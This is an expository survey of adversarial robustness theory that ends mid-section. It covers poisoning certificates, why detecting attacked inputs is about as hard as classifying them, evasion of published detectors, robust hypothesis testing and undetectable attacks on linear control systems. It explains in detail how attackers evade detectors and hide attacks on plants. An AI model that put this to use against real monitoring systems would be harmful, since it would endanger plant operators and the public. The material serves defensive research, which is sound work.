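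Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on an input, with 600 votes for class A and 300 for class B. Each vote that switches from A to B reduces A's lead of 300 by two, so the answer can't change if the attacker adds or removes up to 149 examples. Replacing an example can change two votes, because the removed and added examples may be in different parts of the training data, so the certificate covers up to 74 replacements. The certificate holds whichever examples the attacker chooses and whether or not their labels are correct.

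The defender loses accuracy because each classifier learns from a small part of the data. If a million examples are split into 1,000 parts, each classifier learns from only 1,000 examples. Levine and Feizi could guarantee correct answers on at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which is less than 0.02% of its training set. Under the square-root theorem, by comparison, an attacker can raise a 1% chance of failure to 99% with about 680 replacements in a training set of that size. An input with a large lead in the vote usually has a much smaller chance of failure on clean data, so the attacker may need considerably more replacements.

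## Is detecting an attacked input easier than classifying it correctly?

Most of the bounds so far concern a classifier that must name a class for every input. A system could instead refuse suspicious inputs and pass them to a person or a safe fallback, such as stopping the car. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) points out that in many safety-critical uses a refusal does less harm than a wrong answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, the option to refuse lets a system withstand attacks at most twice as large, even though noticing that somebody has tampered with a picture doesn't require knowing what it showed before.

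### What makes a detector robust

A detector in this sense is a classifier with one extra answer, "refuse", written $\bot$. It is robust on an example $x$ with true label $y$ at budget $\varepsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the unaltered $x$ the label $y$.
- It gives every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ either the label $y$ or a refusal.

The detector's error $R^{\text{ref}}_\varepsilon(g)$ is the probability that a random example fails at least one of the two conditions. Without the first condition, a detector that refuses every input would have zero error.

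In the running example (means 0 and 4, variance 1), an attacker with a budget of 2 can force a 50% error rate on any classifier that never refuses. The table shows what happens if the classifier with its boundary at 2 refuses inputs near that boundary.

| Refusal zone | Unaltered inputs refused or misclassified | Inputs the attacker can get misclassified | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 50% | 50% |
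| 1.5 to 2.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 to 3 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 30.9% |

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) that widening the refusal zone involves this trade-off whatever the two distributions are. The result follows almost directly from their definitions, which count a refusal as an error only when the input is unaltered.

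The best zone in the table has an error of 15.9%, which is also the unavoidable error of a classifier without refusals at a budget of 1. Tramèr's theorem explains why the two errors are equal.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector $g$ is robust on $x$ at budget $\varepsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\tilde x$. Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses. It first runs $g$ on $\tilde x$ and returns the label if there is one. If $g$ refuses, the classifier searches all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\tilde x$ for any that $g$ accepts, and returns that point's label. (If it finds none, it guesses.)

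The search always finds an accepted point, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\tilde x$ and $g$ accepts $x$. It may find a different accepted point $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ away from $x$. Within that distance, $g$ either refuses or gives the right label. Since $g$ accepted $x'$, the label is right.

For example, suppose a class-0 example is at 0 and a class-1 example is at 5. A detector answers "class 0" below 1 and "class 1" above 4, and refuses everything from 1 to 4. It is robust at a budget of 4, because an attacker who starts at 0 can get no further than 4. If the attacker moves the class-0 example to 2, the detector refuses it, so the classifier searches from 0 to 4. The only points the detector accepts in that range are below 1, and it labels them all "class 0".

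The example also shows where the factor of two comes from. To defeat every classifier, the attacker has to move each example 2.5, so that the two meet halfway. To defeat every detector, it has to move one example all the way to the other, a distance of 5. Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a message repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a triple but can correct only one.

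The constructed classifier $h$ fails only on examples where the detector fails, so

$$R_{\varepsilon/2}(h)\le R^{\text{ref}}_\varepsilon(g).$$

Its error on unaltered inputs is also no higher than the detector's, with refusals counted as errors.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse starts from a classifier with attacked error $b$ at budget $\varepsilon/2$. The detector refuses an input if the classifier gives a different answer anywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of it, and otherwise repeats the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier is right everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, and the attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The midpoint is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier labels it correctly. The midpoint is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered input, so if the detector accepts that input, it gives the same correct label. The detector's error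 at budget $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $b$.

Tramèr states this direction for any distance measure, but the proof works only if the midpoint exists. The midpoint exists for vectors of real numbers, but not for strings of bits when the attacker may flip a single bit.

This detector can be much less accurate on unaltered inputs than the classifier it came from, because it also refuses those near the boundary. With the refusal zone from 1 to 3, all the failures in the 15.9% occur without any attack.

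Together, the two directions show that the lowest possible error with refusals at budget $\varepsilon$ equals the unavoidable error without them at $\varepsilon/2$. Lower bounds for classifiers therefore apply to detectors at twice the budget, including those from optimal transport and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness proved by Tsipras and colleagues. (Tramèr's text halves the budget at this point instead of doubling it.)

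The factor of two depends on never counting the refusal of an altered input as an error. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes an MNIST detector with 75.5% accuracy under the definition above when each pixel can change by at most 0.4. For 99.3% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel made the detector refuse, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the car. If the detector must instead answer correctly whenever the change is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget $\varepsilon$, the paper's theorem for two classes compares it with a classifier at budget $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$, so the detector's advantage disappears as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

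### Training data and computing time

The reduction builds a classifier from a trained detector and adds computation only when classifying an input, so the classifier needs no more training examples than the detector did. Robust detection therefore requires at least as much training data as robust classification at half the attack budget.

For a neural network, however, searching for an accepted point is a hard optimisation problem. Trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would produce more than $10^{900}$ candidates. A fast detector may therefore exist for a task that has no fast robust classifier. In particular, the theorem doesn't rule out fast detectors for the artificial tasks in which cryptography makes robust classification slow.

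*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) builds limits on computing power into the problem. In its model, detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification, but not for generative tasks, where an input can have many right answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, one such task can be defended by correcting the answers but not by detecting attacks.

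### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only separate error rates, he subtracted the sum of the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100% to get a lower bound on accuracy. For instance, one CIFAR-10 detector had reported rates of 20% for false alarms, 19% for missed attacks and 5% for ordinary errors, so its accuracy was at least 56% at a Euclidean budget of 4. By the theorem, a slow classifier would then have the same accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best classifier known at the time reached 10%.

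The table compares some of the claims with the best classifiers at the time.

| Images and detector's budget | Accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Euclidean 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 26/255 per pixel | at least 80% | 44% |
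| ImageNet, 10/255 per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, 26/255 per pixel | at least 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. The implied gain in robustness was usually large, but it was seven percentage points or less for three of the 12.

Tramèr thinks it more likely that the tests of these detectors were too weak than that the detectors contained such a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. The MNIST claim at a budget of 8.9 is the hardest to believe, because that budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker can often replace the original with a genuine image of a different digit, which no detector can reject without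 also rejecting that same image when there is no attack.

A very slow classifier might well be more robust than today's fast ones, which would make the detectors' claims less surprising. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computing into robustness on images without more data, and he cites results by Schmidt and colleagues as evidence that data is the limiting factor. His argument rests on experience rather than proof. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that, for some artificial generative tasks, extra computing after the input arrives makes a defence stronger. The slow classifier also does its extra computing at that stage.

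Certified results don't depend on the strength of an attack, and they fit the factor of two well. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. The detector was also fast, so the search wasn't needed in practice, at least in this case.

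### Have later detectors survived?

Detectors had a poor record even before the theorem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods, and none withstood an attacker who knew the detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports attacks on four leading detectors that cut accuracy to 0% and were never detected.

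Newer papers more often include such an attacker in their own tests, with discouraging results. In tests of the detector in *TriScore* (2026) on one network, an attack that ignored the detector got 16% of inputs misclassified and undetected, while an attack that took it into account got 99%. On the other three networks, the second attack got between 86% and 97%. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which introduces another detector, acknowledges that against a fully informed attacker, detection can remain as hard as robust classification.

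A detector from October 2026 did withstand its tests, but it also refused most unaltered images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses the fact that a small change can't carry an input far past the decision boundary, so a successful attack leaves only a small margin. If the network's Lipschitz constant is known, refusing every input with a small enough margin catches every successful attack within the budget. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detector has to estimate that constant near each input. It refused all the attacks tried at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, including those designed against it, along with 93.6% of the unaltered images.

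Training the classifier on attacked images beforehand cut these false alarms to 32.2%. The detector improved because its underlying classifier became more robust, as one would expect if the two tasks are equivalent. Even the improved result implies a classifier with at most 68% accuracy at a budget of 0.25, which is no breakthrough, since classifiers had already reached 66% at the larger budget of 0.85 by 2021.

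### Attackers inside and outside the theorem

The theorem covers attackers who know the detector and make the worst change to a single input within a fixed distance, under any distance measure. A detector may do better against an attacker who doesn't know it exists or can't find the worst change.

The theorem doesn't cover stickers and other patches because patch size isn't a distance: it violates the triangle inequality. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image can each be within the attacker's budget, but a single patch covering both would cover nearly the whole image. The argument still works in a weaker form, since a detector robust to any two patches would give a slow classifier robust to one. In practice, patch detectors have fared little better than other detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against attackers who knew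 how they worked, and only one of those that detect or outline the patch remained largely unaffected.

Refusing can help much more when the defender doesn't know which directions the attacker can move in. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) lets the attacker make changes of any size, but only within a random subspace of the network's internal features. Under certain conditions, a classifier is provably robust to this attacker if it can refuse to answer, but not if it must always answer. A defender who doesn't know the subspace can't run the search that would turn the detector into a classifier.

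Detecting attacks is easier over a long series of inputs, because weak evidence from each input adds up and the detector only has to detect whether the series as a whole is abnormal, even if it misses individual attacks. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a window of recent inputs with a set of clean ones. Against an attacker who knew the test, it detected 82% of windows with 10 attacked CIFAR-10 images and 99.8% of windows with 20, at a false-alarm rate of 5% per window.

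The attacker can still hide by attacking rarely. In windows of 50 images, even an attack not designed to evade the detector was caught only 35% of the time when 10 of the images were attacked, but 90% of the time when 20 were. Some attackers can't attack rarely, because without access to the network they have to send many similar queries to find a change that works. *AdvQDet* (2024) tested two earlier detectors that look for such queries, and both failed against every detector-aware attack. The paper's own detector caught all six attacks after an average of at most three queries.

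## How fast can a detector expose an attacker by watching many observations?

Suppose a sensor's readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an attack raises the mean to 0.2. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.08, so a single reading is almost no help in detecting the attack. But the average of 1,000 independent readings has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which makes a shift of 0.2 obvious.

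The Chernoff-Stein lemma gives the speed at which a test improves with more readings. It assumes that the readings are independent and all come from the same distribution, $P_0$ in normal operation or $P_1$ during an attack. The operator tolerates a false alarm on the whole series with a fixed probability $\alpha$. Let $\beta_n$ be the lowest probability of missing an attack that any test of $n$ readings can then reach. For every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

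$$-\frac1n\ln\beta_n\ \to\ D(P_0\|P_1),$$

provided this Kullback-Leibler divergence is finite. The limit is called the error exponent. In the example it is 0.02, so in the long run the miss probability falls tenfold with every 115 readings. For normal distributions with equal variance, the exponent is half the squared distance between the means in standard deviations, so an attacker who halves the shift quadruples the number of readings the detector needs.

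To keep false alarms rare, a test has to accept the typical series from normal operation. Over such a series of $n$ readings, the evidence for normal operation adds up to about $nD(P_0\|P_1)$, so the probability that an attack produces such a series and is missed is only about $e^{-nD(P_0\|P_1)}$. A stricter limit on false alarms raises the number of readings needed but doesn't change the error exponent $D(P_0\|P_1)$.

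### When the attacker can replace some readings

The ordinary test adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, so a single forged reading can outweigh many genuine ones. Suppose readings are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is 0 without an attack and 2 under attack. A reading $x$ then contributes $2x-2$ in favor of "attack", so an average attack-free reading contributes $-2$. One forged reading of 10 contributes 18 and cancels nine of these. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, Huber (1965) wanted a test in which a small minority of readings can never override the majority, so he limited each reading's likelihood ratio to a range between two fixed numbers $c'$ and $c''$.

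In Huber's model, the attacker replaces each reading with probability $r$, regardless of its value, and can draw the replacements from any distribution. The attacker can do this in both classes, causing false alarms during normal operation and hiding an attack while it is under way.

The optimal test is the likelihood ratio test between a least favourable pair of distributions, $Q_0$ for normal operation and $Q_1$ for an attack, each chosen from those permitted. Whatever the threshold, no other permitted distributions make either kind of error more likely under this test. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test does better against this pair, so no other test has a better worst case.

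To cause false alarms, the attacker should put the replacements where readings point most strongly to an attack. But each replacement makes such readings more common in normal operation and therefore less telling. The attacker does best to spread the replacements so that the highest ratios all come down to the same level, $c''$. In the densities that Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, write out, this gives

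$$q_0(x)=\begin{cases}(1-r)\,p_0(x) & \text{where } p_1(x)/p_0(x)<c'',\\ (1-r)\,p_1(x)/c'' & \text{elsewhere,}\end{cases}$$

where $c''$ is the value that makes the total probability 1. The density $q_1$ follows in the same way, with a floor $c'$ instead of a cap. The ratio $q_1/q_0$ is then the original likelihood ratio clipped to the range from $c'$ to $c''$.

With normal distributions centered at 0 and 2 and a replaced share of 10%, the range is 1/4 to 4, and all the replacements in normal operation lie above 1.69. A forged reading of 10 now counts no more than one of 1.7. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) point out in *Minimax Robust Detection* that the worst outliers look like clean data from the other class, so an operator can't expect to find them by looking for extreme values.

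The table gives the worst-case exponent for this example, which is the divergence between the least favourable distributions.

| Replaced share | Range of the clipped ratio | Error exponent | Readings per tenfold drop in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1/19 to 19 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1/4 to 4 | 0.66 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 1/2.2 to 2.2 | 0.26 | 8.7 |
| 30% | 1/1.45 to 1.45 | 0.065 | 35 |
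| 40% | 1/1.02 to 1.02 | 0.0002 | about 12,000 |

The clipped test is optimal for every number of readings, not just in the long run. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, proves that a least favourable pair for one reading is also least favourable for any larger number. If the attacker may instead choose any distribution within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original, no such pair exists and only long-run guarantees remain.

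The designer has to know the replaced share to set the clipping limits. In this example a bad guess does little harm, because a test built for 1% that decides by the sign of the clipped sum fails only when the true share exceeds about 35%. But Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, constructed distributions over just three values for which slightly underestimating the share makes the test no better than guessing, however many readings it gets. For the same kind of distributions, even when the designer knows the share exactly, a tiny increase in it can multiply the number of readings needed by an arbitrarily large factor.

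Vallinayagam and colleagues' other main result limits how much an attacker gains by seeing the whole series before deciding which readings to replace. They proved that, up to a constant factor, the detector needs no more readings against this attacker than against one who replaces a slightly larger share of the readings at random.

### The share at which every test fails

The exponent reaches zero when the attacker can make the two classes identical. This requires distributions $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the replacements, with densities $h_0$ and $h_1$, such that

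$$(1-r)\,p_0+r\,h_0=(1-r)\,p_1+r\,h_1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-r)(p_0-p_1)=r\,(h_1-h_0).$$

Let $T$ be the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$. Wherever $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$, the replacements have to fill the gap, and the total gap is $(1-r)T$. The attacker has an amount $r$ of probability available for this, so it succeeds if $r\ge(1-r)T$, which is the same as

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{T}{1+T}.$$

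At this share, the attacker makes $h_1$ proportional to $p_0-p_1$ where $p_0$ is larger, and $h_0$ proportional to $p_1-p_0$ elsewhere. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, $T$ is 0.683 and the limit is about 41%, so the exponent in the table is almost zero at 40%. Fauß and colleagues report a limit of about 28% for two normals with means $-2$ and 0 and standard deviations 2 and 4, which matches the formula.

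The limit is lower if the attacker can choose which readings to replace based on their values, for instance by removing the revealing ones. Saha and Ramdas study the larger set of distributions this attacker can produce, for which the limit is $T/2$, or 34% for the same normal distributions.

Both limits assume that replacements also occur in normal operation. If they occur only during an attack, an attacker who replaces 41% of the readings at random can't avoid detection. The other 59% still come from the attack distribution, and the same kind of calculation gives an exponent of 0.35. A detector therefore does much better if the operator can guarantee that readings taken in normal operation haven't been replaced.

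### An attacker who reacts to every reading

Huber's attacker can forge anything but controls only some readings. Another kind of attacker can influence every reading within limits and chooses each move after seeing all the earlier readings. *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2018) describes this with two sets of distributions, $\mathcal P_0$ for normal operation and $\mathcal P_1$ for an attack. At every step, the adversary may pick a new distribution from the relevant set. Because this is allowed in normal operation too, the result also covers natural drift and dependence between readings, as long as each reading's distribution, given the past, stays in the set.

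Their theorem states that, with false alarms held below a fixed level, the best error exponent is

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_0,\;q\in\mathcal P_1}D(p\|q).$$

This is the same exponent the detector would face if the adversary fixed the closest pair $p^*$, $q^*$ in advance, so adapting to past observations does not help the adversary in the long run.

The theorem requires that the readings take finitely many values, that the minimum is finite, and that both sets are closed and convex. Convexity means that a set also contains every mixture of its members. Brandão and colleagues show why this matters with an attacker who can use either of two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. Choosing between them at random gives the same results as a fair coin. A designer who lists only the two biased coins would wrongly conclude that the attack is easy to detect.

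Take a binary sensor that reports 1 with probability 0.4 to 0.5 in normal operation and 0.6 to 0.7 under attack. The closest pair is 0.5 and 0.6, and the exponent is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx0.020.$$

The best test compares the likelihood of the series under 0.5 with its likelihood under 0.6. Each 0 multiplies this ratio by 1.25 and each 1 multiplies it by 0.833. In normal operation, the logarithm of the ratio rises by at least 0.020 per reading on average, even if the probability varies between 0.4 and 0.5 from step to step. After $n$ readings the ratio is therefore very likely to be near $e^{0.020n}$ or higher, and the detector can raise an alarm when it is clearly lower. Under attack, the average factor is 1 if the adversary chooses 0.6 and less than 1 for anything higher. No strategy can push the expected ratio above 1, even by using past readings, so by Markov's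 inequality the ratio reaches $e^{0.020n}$ with probability at most $e^{-0.020n}$. The general proof establishes both the growth in normal operation and the bound under attack for any closest pair.

At this rate, the detector needs $\ln(100)/0.0204$, or roughly 226, readings to reach a miss probability of 1%. If the sensor instead had fixed probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, the detector would need 24.

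The figure of 226 is optimistic because the exponent describes only the long-run rate. A test that misses 1% of attacks after 226 readings raises a false alarm in roughly a quarter of normal series. Getting both errors down to 1% takes about 530 readings. Brandão and colleagues have a second theorem for tests in which both errors must shrink exponentially, and again the adversary gains nothing by reacting. In the example, the exponent for such tests is only 0.005.

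These tests need to remember just the number of ones so far, but even that count grows without limit. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, study a detector that can be in only $S$ internal states and an adversary who also sees its past states. The worst fixed pair again determines the exponent, this time for the rate at which the error falls as $S$ grows. For the binary sensor, their formula gives a lowest possible long-run error of

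$$\frac{1}{1+1.5^{(S-1)/2}}.$$

The smallest detector that can be wrong less than 1% of the time has 24 states, which fit into five bits. More readings don't lower this limit. The detector that comes close to it moves between states at random and rarely leaves its two extreme states, so it is slow to change its decision.

### Secret test signals

The detectors discussed so far only watch, but in *Hypothesis Testing for Adversarial Channels* (Modak, Sangwan and colleagues, 2023), the defender sends signals through the system and observes the responses. At each step, the adversary chooses how the system responds, from one set of possibilities in normal operation and another under attack. The adversary knows the defender's method but not the defender's secret random choices.

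For example, suppose the defender can send a 0 or a 1, and a healthy system answers 1 half the time in either case. An attacker can switch the system between two settings:

| Setting | Chance of answering 1 after signal 0 | Chance of answering 1 after signal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the attacker knows the signal, it can imitate a healthy system exactly by choosing setting B three quarters of the time after a 0 and one quarter after a 1. The exponent is therefore zero for any fixed sequence of signals. If the defender and the detector share a secret random sequence, the attacker has to use the same mixture for both signals. Its best choice is an even mixture, which makes the answer 1 with probability 0.4 after a 0 and 0.6 after a 1. The 2023 paper's formula then gives an exponent of about 0.020, the same as for the binary sensor.

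When the signals are random and the detector doesn't know them either, the best exponent is an open problem. The paper gives an example in which the detector learns nothing from signals drawn independently at each step, but can expose the attack when they are drawn in pairs.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A test of fixed length keeps reading even when the answer is already obvious, and has to decide at the end even when it is not. A sequential test stops as soon as the evidence for either answer reaches a set level. In Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, the adversary again picks a new distribution at each step after seeing the past. They proved that a sequential test that finishes within $n$ readings with high probability can achieve

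$$\min_{p,\,q}D(q\|p)\ \text{ for false alarms}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{p,\,q}D(p\|q)\ \text{ for misses}$$

at the same time. A test of fixed length can reach either value only by letting the other error shrink more slowly than exponentially. Their test keeps two running sums, because the closest pair may differ between the two directions of the divergence.

For the binary sensor, 0.5 and 0.6 are the closest pair in both directions, and the sequential test's error exponents are both about 0.020, four times the exponent of a fixed-length test that treats the two errors equally. The gain is smaller at realistic error levels. With both error probabilities at 1%, the sequential test needs about 225 readings on average, compared with 530 for the fixed-length test. With both at one in a million, it needs about 680, compared with 2,200.

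These averages hold only if the adversary stays within the two sets. If the sensor reports 1 with probability 0.55, which is in neither set, the evidence has almost no tendency to favor one set over the other. The 1% test then takes about 520 readings on average and is almost equally likely to give either answer.

A plant's detector runs all the time, so its operator would like to limit false alarms over its whole life rather than over one series of readings. Saha and Ramdas combine Huber's clipping with such a limit. Their test keeps a running product that starts at 1 and whose expected value never rises in normal operation, even if an adversary corrupts readings in response to earlier ones. If the detector raises an alarm when the product reaches 1,000, the probability that it ever raises a false one is at most 0.1%. However, the test can never confirm that there is no attack. The product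 also tends to shrink during a long normal period, so it takes longer to reach 1,000 if an attack begins late. Saha and Ramdas mention detecting such changes from normal operation to attack as a further use of their method.

Quang proved in *Robust Sequential Testing* that the clipped sequential test built on Huber's least favourable pair is nearly as fast as possible, measured by the average number of observations it needs in the worst case. The result holds when the replaced share is small and the two classes are close together.

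### When the allowed distributions overlap

All of these guarantees fail if even one distribution is allowed both in normal operation and under attack, because the adversary can then use it in both cases. In Huber's model, this happens when the replaced share reaches $T/(1+T)$. For secret test signals, the two sets of allowed distributions, which must not overlap, contain all mixtures of the possible responses.

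Sets that are separate but close together are nearly as bad. If the attack range of the binary sensor started at 0.51 instead of 0.6, the exponent would be 0.0002, and a 1% miss rate would take about 23,000 readings instead of 226.

An attacker can produce this change by interfering less often. Suppose it raises the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 on a random tenth of the readings. The detector doesn't know which readings are affected, so it sees a sensor that reports 1 with probability 0.51. The detector needs 23,000 readings, and the attacker has altered about 2,300 of them, ten times as many as it could alter before the same detector caught a constant attack. If the attacker may interfere as rarely as it likes, the two sets touch, and no test can guarantee detection at any exponential rate.

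## How much harm can an undetected attacker do to a linear control system?

Given enough readings, a detector can expose an attack that keeps changing their distribution. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to keep the readings close to normal, and the operator needs to know how far the plant can stray while they do. For linear systems, this can be proved exactly. The harm has no limit in some of these systems, and in others a simple formula gives the maximum.

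### The Kalman filter and its residuals

A linear control system with noise follows two equations:

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+w_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k+v_k.$$

The vector $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$, such as its levels, temperatures or speeds. The commands to valves and motors are $u_k$, the sensor readings are $y_k$, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are independent, normally distributed noise. The operator knows the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ but can't see the state, so software has to estimate it. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which has the smallest possible mean squared error when there is no attack:

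$$\hat x_{k+1}=A\hat x_k+Bu_k+Kz_k,\qquad z_k=y_k-C\hat x_k.$$

Here $z_k$ is the residual, and the matrix $K$ sets how strongly it corrects the estimate. For example, suppose a water tank's level changes only through a known inflow and random disturbances of variance 0.5 per step, and the sensor's noise has variance 1. In the long run, the filter's prediction of the level has a mean squared error of 1. The residual has variance 2, half from the prediction error and half from the sensor noise.

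Raw readings vary with the plant's state, but in normal operation the residuals are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a known covariance $\Sigma_z$. A detector that looks only at residuals loses no information, because anyone who knows the commands can compute the readings from the residuals. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review by Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), lists several detectors of this kind. The chi-squared test compares the squared size of each residual with a threshold, while others add up small deviations or average over a window of recent residuals. The review defines an attack as stealthy if the chosen detector's statistic stays below its threshold, so an attack can be stealthy against one detector and detected by another. The limits below apply to all detectors.

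### Zero dynamics

Suppose first that there is no noise. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from the fact that an attack is undetectable exactly when an unattacked plant could have produced the same readings from some starting state. Because the system is linear, we can subtract the two cases from each other. What remains is an attack and a starting state that together produce readings of zero forever, and the motion of the state in this case is the system's zero dynamics. Such an attack exists if and only if some number $s$, some nonzero state $x$ and some input $g$ satisfy

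$$(sI-A)\,x=B_ag,\qquad Cx+D_ag=0,$$

where $B_a$ and $D_a$ describe which parts of the plant and which sensors the attacker can reach. The number $s$ is an invariant zero. In discrete time, the hidden motion is multiplied by $s$ at every step, so it dies out if $|s|<1$ and grows without limit if $|s|>1$.

For example, suppose two leaky tanks keep 90% and 80% of their water at each step, and a single sensor reports the difference between their levels. Without an attack, the operator can work out both levels from two readings, because the tanks drain at different rates. But an attacker who controls both inflows can raise both levels together by any amount while the sensor shows zero. If the attacker controls only the first inflow, the only invariant zero is 0.8, with $x=(1,1)$ and $g=-0.1$, so the hidden motion shrinks by 20% at every step and soon does no harm. If the second tank were replaced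 by a process that grows by 10% per step on its own, the zero would be 1.1 and the hidden motion would keep growing.

*Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles*, a 2024 paper on steering, makes the same distinction. It calls a zero-dynamics attack disruptive only if the zero is unstable, and notes that such attacks are impossible in a system without invariant zeros. Knowing the starting state can also help the operator. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) says that zero-dynamics attacks are undetectable when the detector has no information about the starting state. In the tank example, an attacker who controls only the first inflow can make the readings match a different starting state but not the true one, so an operator who knows both starting levels would notice. Knowing the levels doesn't help against an attacker who controls both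 inflows.

Secret test signals can expose cruder attackers, such as those who play back old recordings, but they don't help against these attacks. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that no signal the operator adds affects whether undetectable attacks exist, and that the attacker needn't know the signal. In a linear system, the signal changes the readings by the same amount with or without the attack. The same argument applies to noise, so an attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) likewise describes zero-dynamics attacks as perfectly stealthy against detectors based on output residuals.

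Pasqualetti and colleagues found undetectable attacks on models of real-world systems. One destabilises a power grid with three generators, and another steals water from a reservoir in a supply network.

### Half of the sensors

If an attacker forges readings, the operator may know that something is wrong and still be unable to find the true state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a noiseless plant with $p$ sensors. The attacker controls at most $q$ of them, always the same ones, and can make them report anything. The operator can recover the state in every such case if and only if

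$$\text{every nonzero state } z \text{ affects more than } 2q \text{ sensors},$$

where a state affects a sensor if it produces a nonzero reading there at some point as it evolves.

To see why, suppose two possible states differ by a $z$ that affects only $2q$ sensors. If the system is in the first state, the attacker can make $q$ of these sensors report what they would show in the second. Half of the $2q$ sensors then match the first state, half match the second, and all other sensors match both, so the operator can't tell which half is false. Conversely, if two states are each consistent with the readings when at most $q$ sensors are false, their difference affects at most $2q$ sensors.

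A state can affect at most all $p$ sensors, so the operator cannot recover it if half or more of the sensors may be false. If two of five thermometers in a tank are false, the three true readings are still the majority. If two of four are false, the false readings can agree with each other, and the operator cannot tell which pair is true. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gives an equivalent condition for recovery when $q$ sensors may be false, which is that the operator could still work out the state after losing any $2q$ sensors.

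Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all matrices $A$ and $C$ tolerate the maximum number of false sensors, which is 2 out of 5, or 49 out of 100. The exceptions are matrices with special structure, which real plants often have. If only two of a plant's 100 sensors respond to the pressure in one pipe, a single false sensor can hide the true pressure. Detection is easier, because an attack on $q$ sensors can't go unnoticed if every state affects more than $q$ sensors. The same factor of two separates detecting an attacked image from classifying it correctly.

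Even when the operator can recover the state, doing so may take a lot of computation, because finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues give a fast method based on convex optimisation, but it needs a stronger condition. With noise, the operator can't recover the state exactly, and *Secure State Estimation* (2015) derives optimal bounds on the remaining error.

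### A stealth level for noisy systems

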